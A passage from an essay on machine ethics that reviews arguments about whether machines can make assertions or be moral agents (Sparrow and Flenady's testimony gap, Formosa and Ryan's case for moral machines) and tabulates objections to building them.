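Gogoshin's other replies better support the case for moral machines. A thoughtful reader might take a message on a tea towel seriously without knowing who wrote it. People also do wrong more often from weakness or inattention than from ignorance of what is right, and a machine might follow its own advice more reliably than a person would. It might also notice and be moved by what matters morally without being capable of remorse.

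Sparrow's argument is also much more convincing for Adam's dilemma than for everyday duties. Any clerk at the bank should refuse to give the neighbour's records to a stranger, whatever the clerk's history or character, and a person can say so with authority without having suffered a breach of confidence. Much of what designers want from a moral machine is that it carry out ordinary duties like this one.

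### Who stands behind a machine's words?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the point about authority from moral advice to claims of every kind. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action. A person who asserts a claim undertakes to defend it and to act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't understand that this is a reason to run. The child has said the words without really making the claim. Sparrow and Flenady's argument is:

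1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

They conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe or do something only if a person vouches for it. People rarely notice this because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already.

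The argument implies that an AI that only lists targets is no better than an autonomous weapon if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list. The soldiers pull the triggers, but nobody vouches for the choice of targets. Making someone vouch for the list may also be unfair if that person cannot check it.

One could reply that people learn from things that assert nothing, such as thermometers. Brandom similarly accepts that if a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees red things, the squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, although the parrot hasn't claimed anything. Sparrow and Flenady answer that the person who relies on the parrot is responsible for judging it reliable.

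That is reasonable for a thermometer, which the person can check against another one. A moral adviser is harder to check, because no instrument measures whether an act is wrong. But if a machine gives its reasons, people can sometimes assess them directly. Suppose its reason is that the neighbour gave her records to the bank in confidence. The clerk can confirm this and see why it matters, and the reason is as good as if a manager had given it. The testimony gap is therefore a problem mainly when people accept a machine's verdict without being able to judge its reasons.

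The argument also can't show that machines are not moral agents, because its second premise assumes that they aren't. Sparrow and Flenady say they are addressing readers who already accept this. If Semler is right that a machine could in principle be responsible for its actions, such a machine could stand behind its own words.

Until then, somebody else must vouch for the machine. Sparrow and Flenady think that a community can decide who may do this, much as it decides whom to trust as an expert, and can later change its mind. The person need not understand every detail of how the machine works, but must be able to defend relying on it. A customer who complained about a decision by a bank's AI would then be entitled to an answer from someone who could justify the decision, not just report that the machine had made it.

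### Should anyone build moral machines?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, quote their conclusion that "the motivations for developing moral machines do not withstand closer inspection". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to machines that reason about morality by themselves, beyond questions of safety and security, but not to making machines safe.

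Formosa and Ryan reply that the answer depends on what kind of machine people build and what they use it for. They divide Moor's explicit ethical agents into those that handle one field, such as medicine, and those that could handle almost any situation. They distinguish both from full ethical agents, which would also have consciousness and free will. They also answer several arguments against building any of them.

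One objection to artificial moral agents is that trying to build them may be pointless if people can't define ethics for a computer. Formosa and Ryan reply that people couldn't write down how to play Go expertly either, and machines learned to play it anyway. The comparison is limited, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas people disagree about which moral judgements are correct. But for simple machines the objection is clearly mistaken. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They think engineers could already build a crude version, though they leave open whether anyone should.

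**Robots should remain our servants.** If robots became moral agents, it might be wrong to use them as slaves. Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need moral reasoning, and that a car with one simple moral rule has no important moral status. They argue that only full ethical agents would clearly have a right not to be slaves, and that this would be a reason to treat them well, not to avoid creating them. They add that existing in a world with robot slavery might be better for such agents than not existing. This is a poor defence, because a slave-owner could say the same about breeding slaves.

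No moral theory has universal support, so any choice of theory for a machine will be controversial. Formosa and Ryan answer that people still agree about a lot, including that it is wrong to kill for fun, and that they broadly agree on the rules of war and the main principles of medical ethics. This supports the Andersons' policy of leaving disputed questions to people.

Formosa and Ryan conclude that there is a strong case for developing moral machines responsibly and using them in some settings. MedEthEx's antibiotic case shows why safety alone may not be enough, since the ethicist rejected the course that was safer for the patient's health. A machine with that job would need to take the patient's autonomy into account. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could still say that the job should go to a nurse. The reason to build a moral machine is therefore strongest where a machine will do the work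 anyway and must decide too quickly or too often for a person to check each decision.

The objections do not all bear on such a machine in the same way as on a full moral agent.

| Objection | Machine with limited moral reasoning | Full moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can codify morality | A problem for hand-written rules, especially outside a narrow field | A problem only if its judgement consists of such rules |
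| Machines don't act for reasons | Counts against letting it decide who dies | Rules it out, if no machine can have beliefs and desires |
| Machines don't feel | Matters if the lack of feeling causes mistakes | Rules it out, if agency needs feeling |
| Dilemmas belong to people | Counts against giving it decisions like Adam's | Rules it out, if remorse is necessary and machines can't feel it |
| Nobody answers for its claims | Requires a person to vouch for it | Would not apply, since it could answer for itself |
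| People disagree about ethics | Limits it to questions with broad agreement | Would not rule it out, since human moral agents disagree too |

Véliz would dispute the entry on feeling for limited machines, arguing that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are a single category because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without feeling. MedEthEx feels nothing and still agrees with its ethicist about the antibiotic, but it is only a partial test of this claim because people had already identified the moral problem for it. A better test would be a machine that had to identify the problem itself in an unfamiliar hospital.
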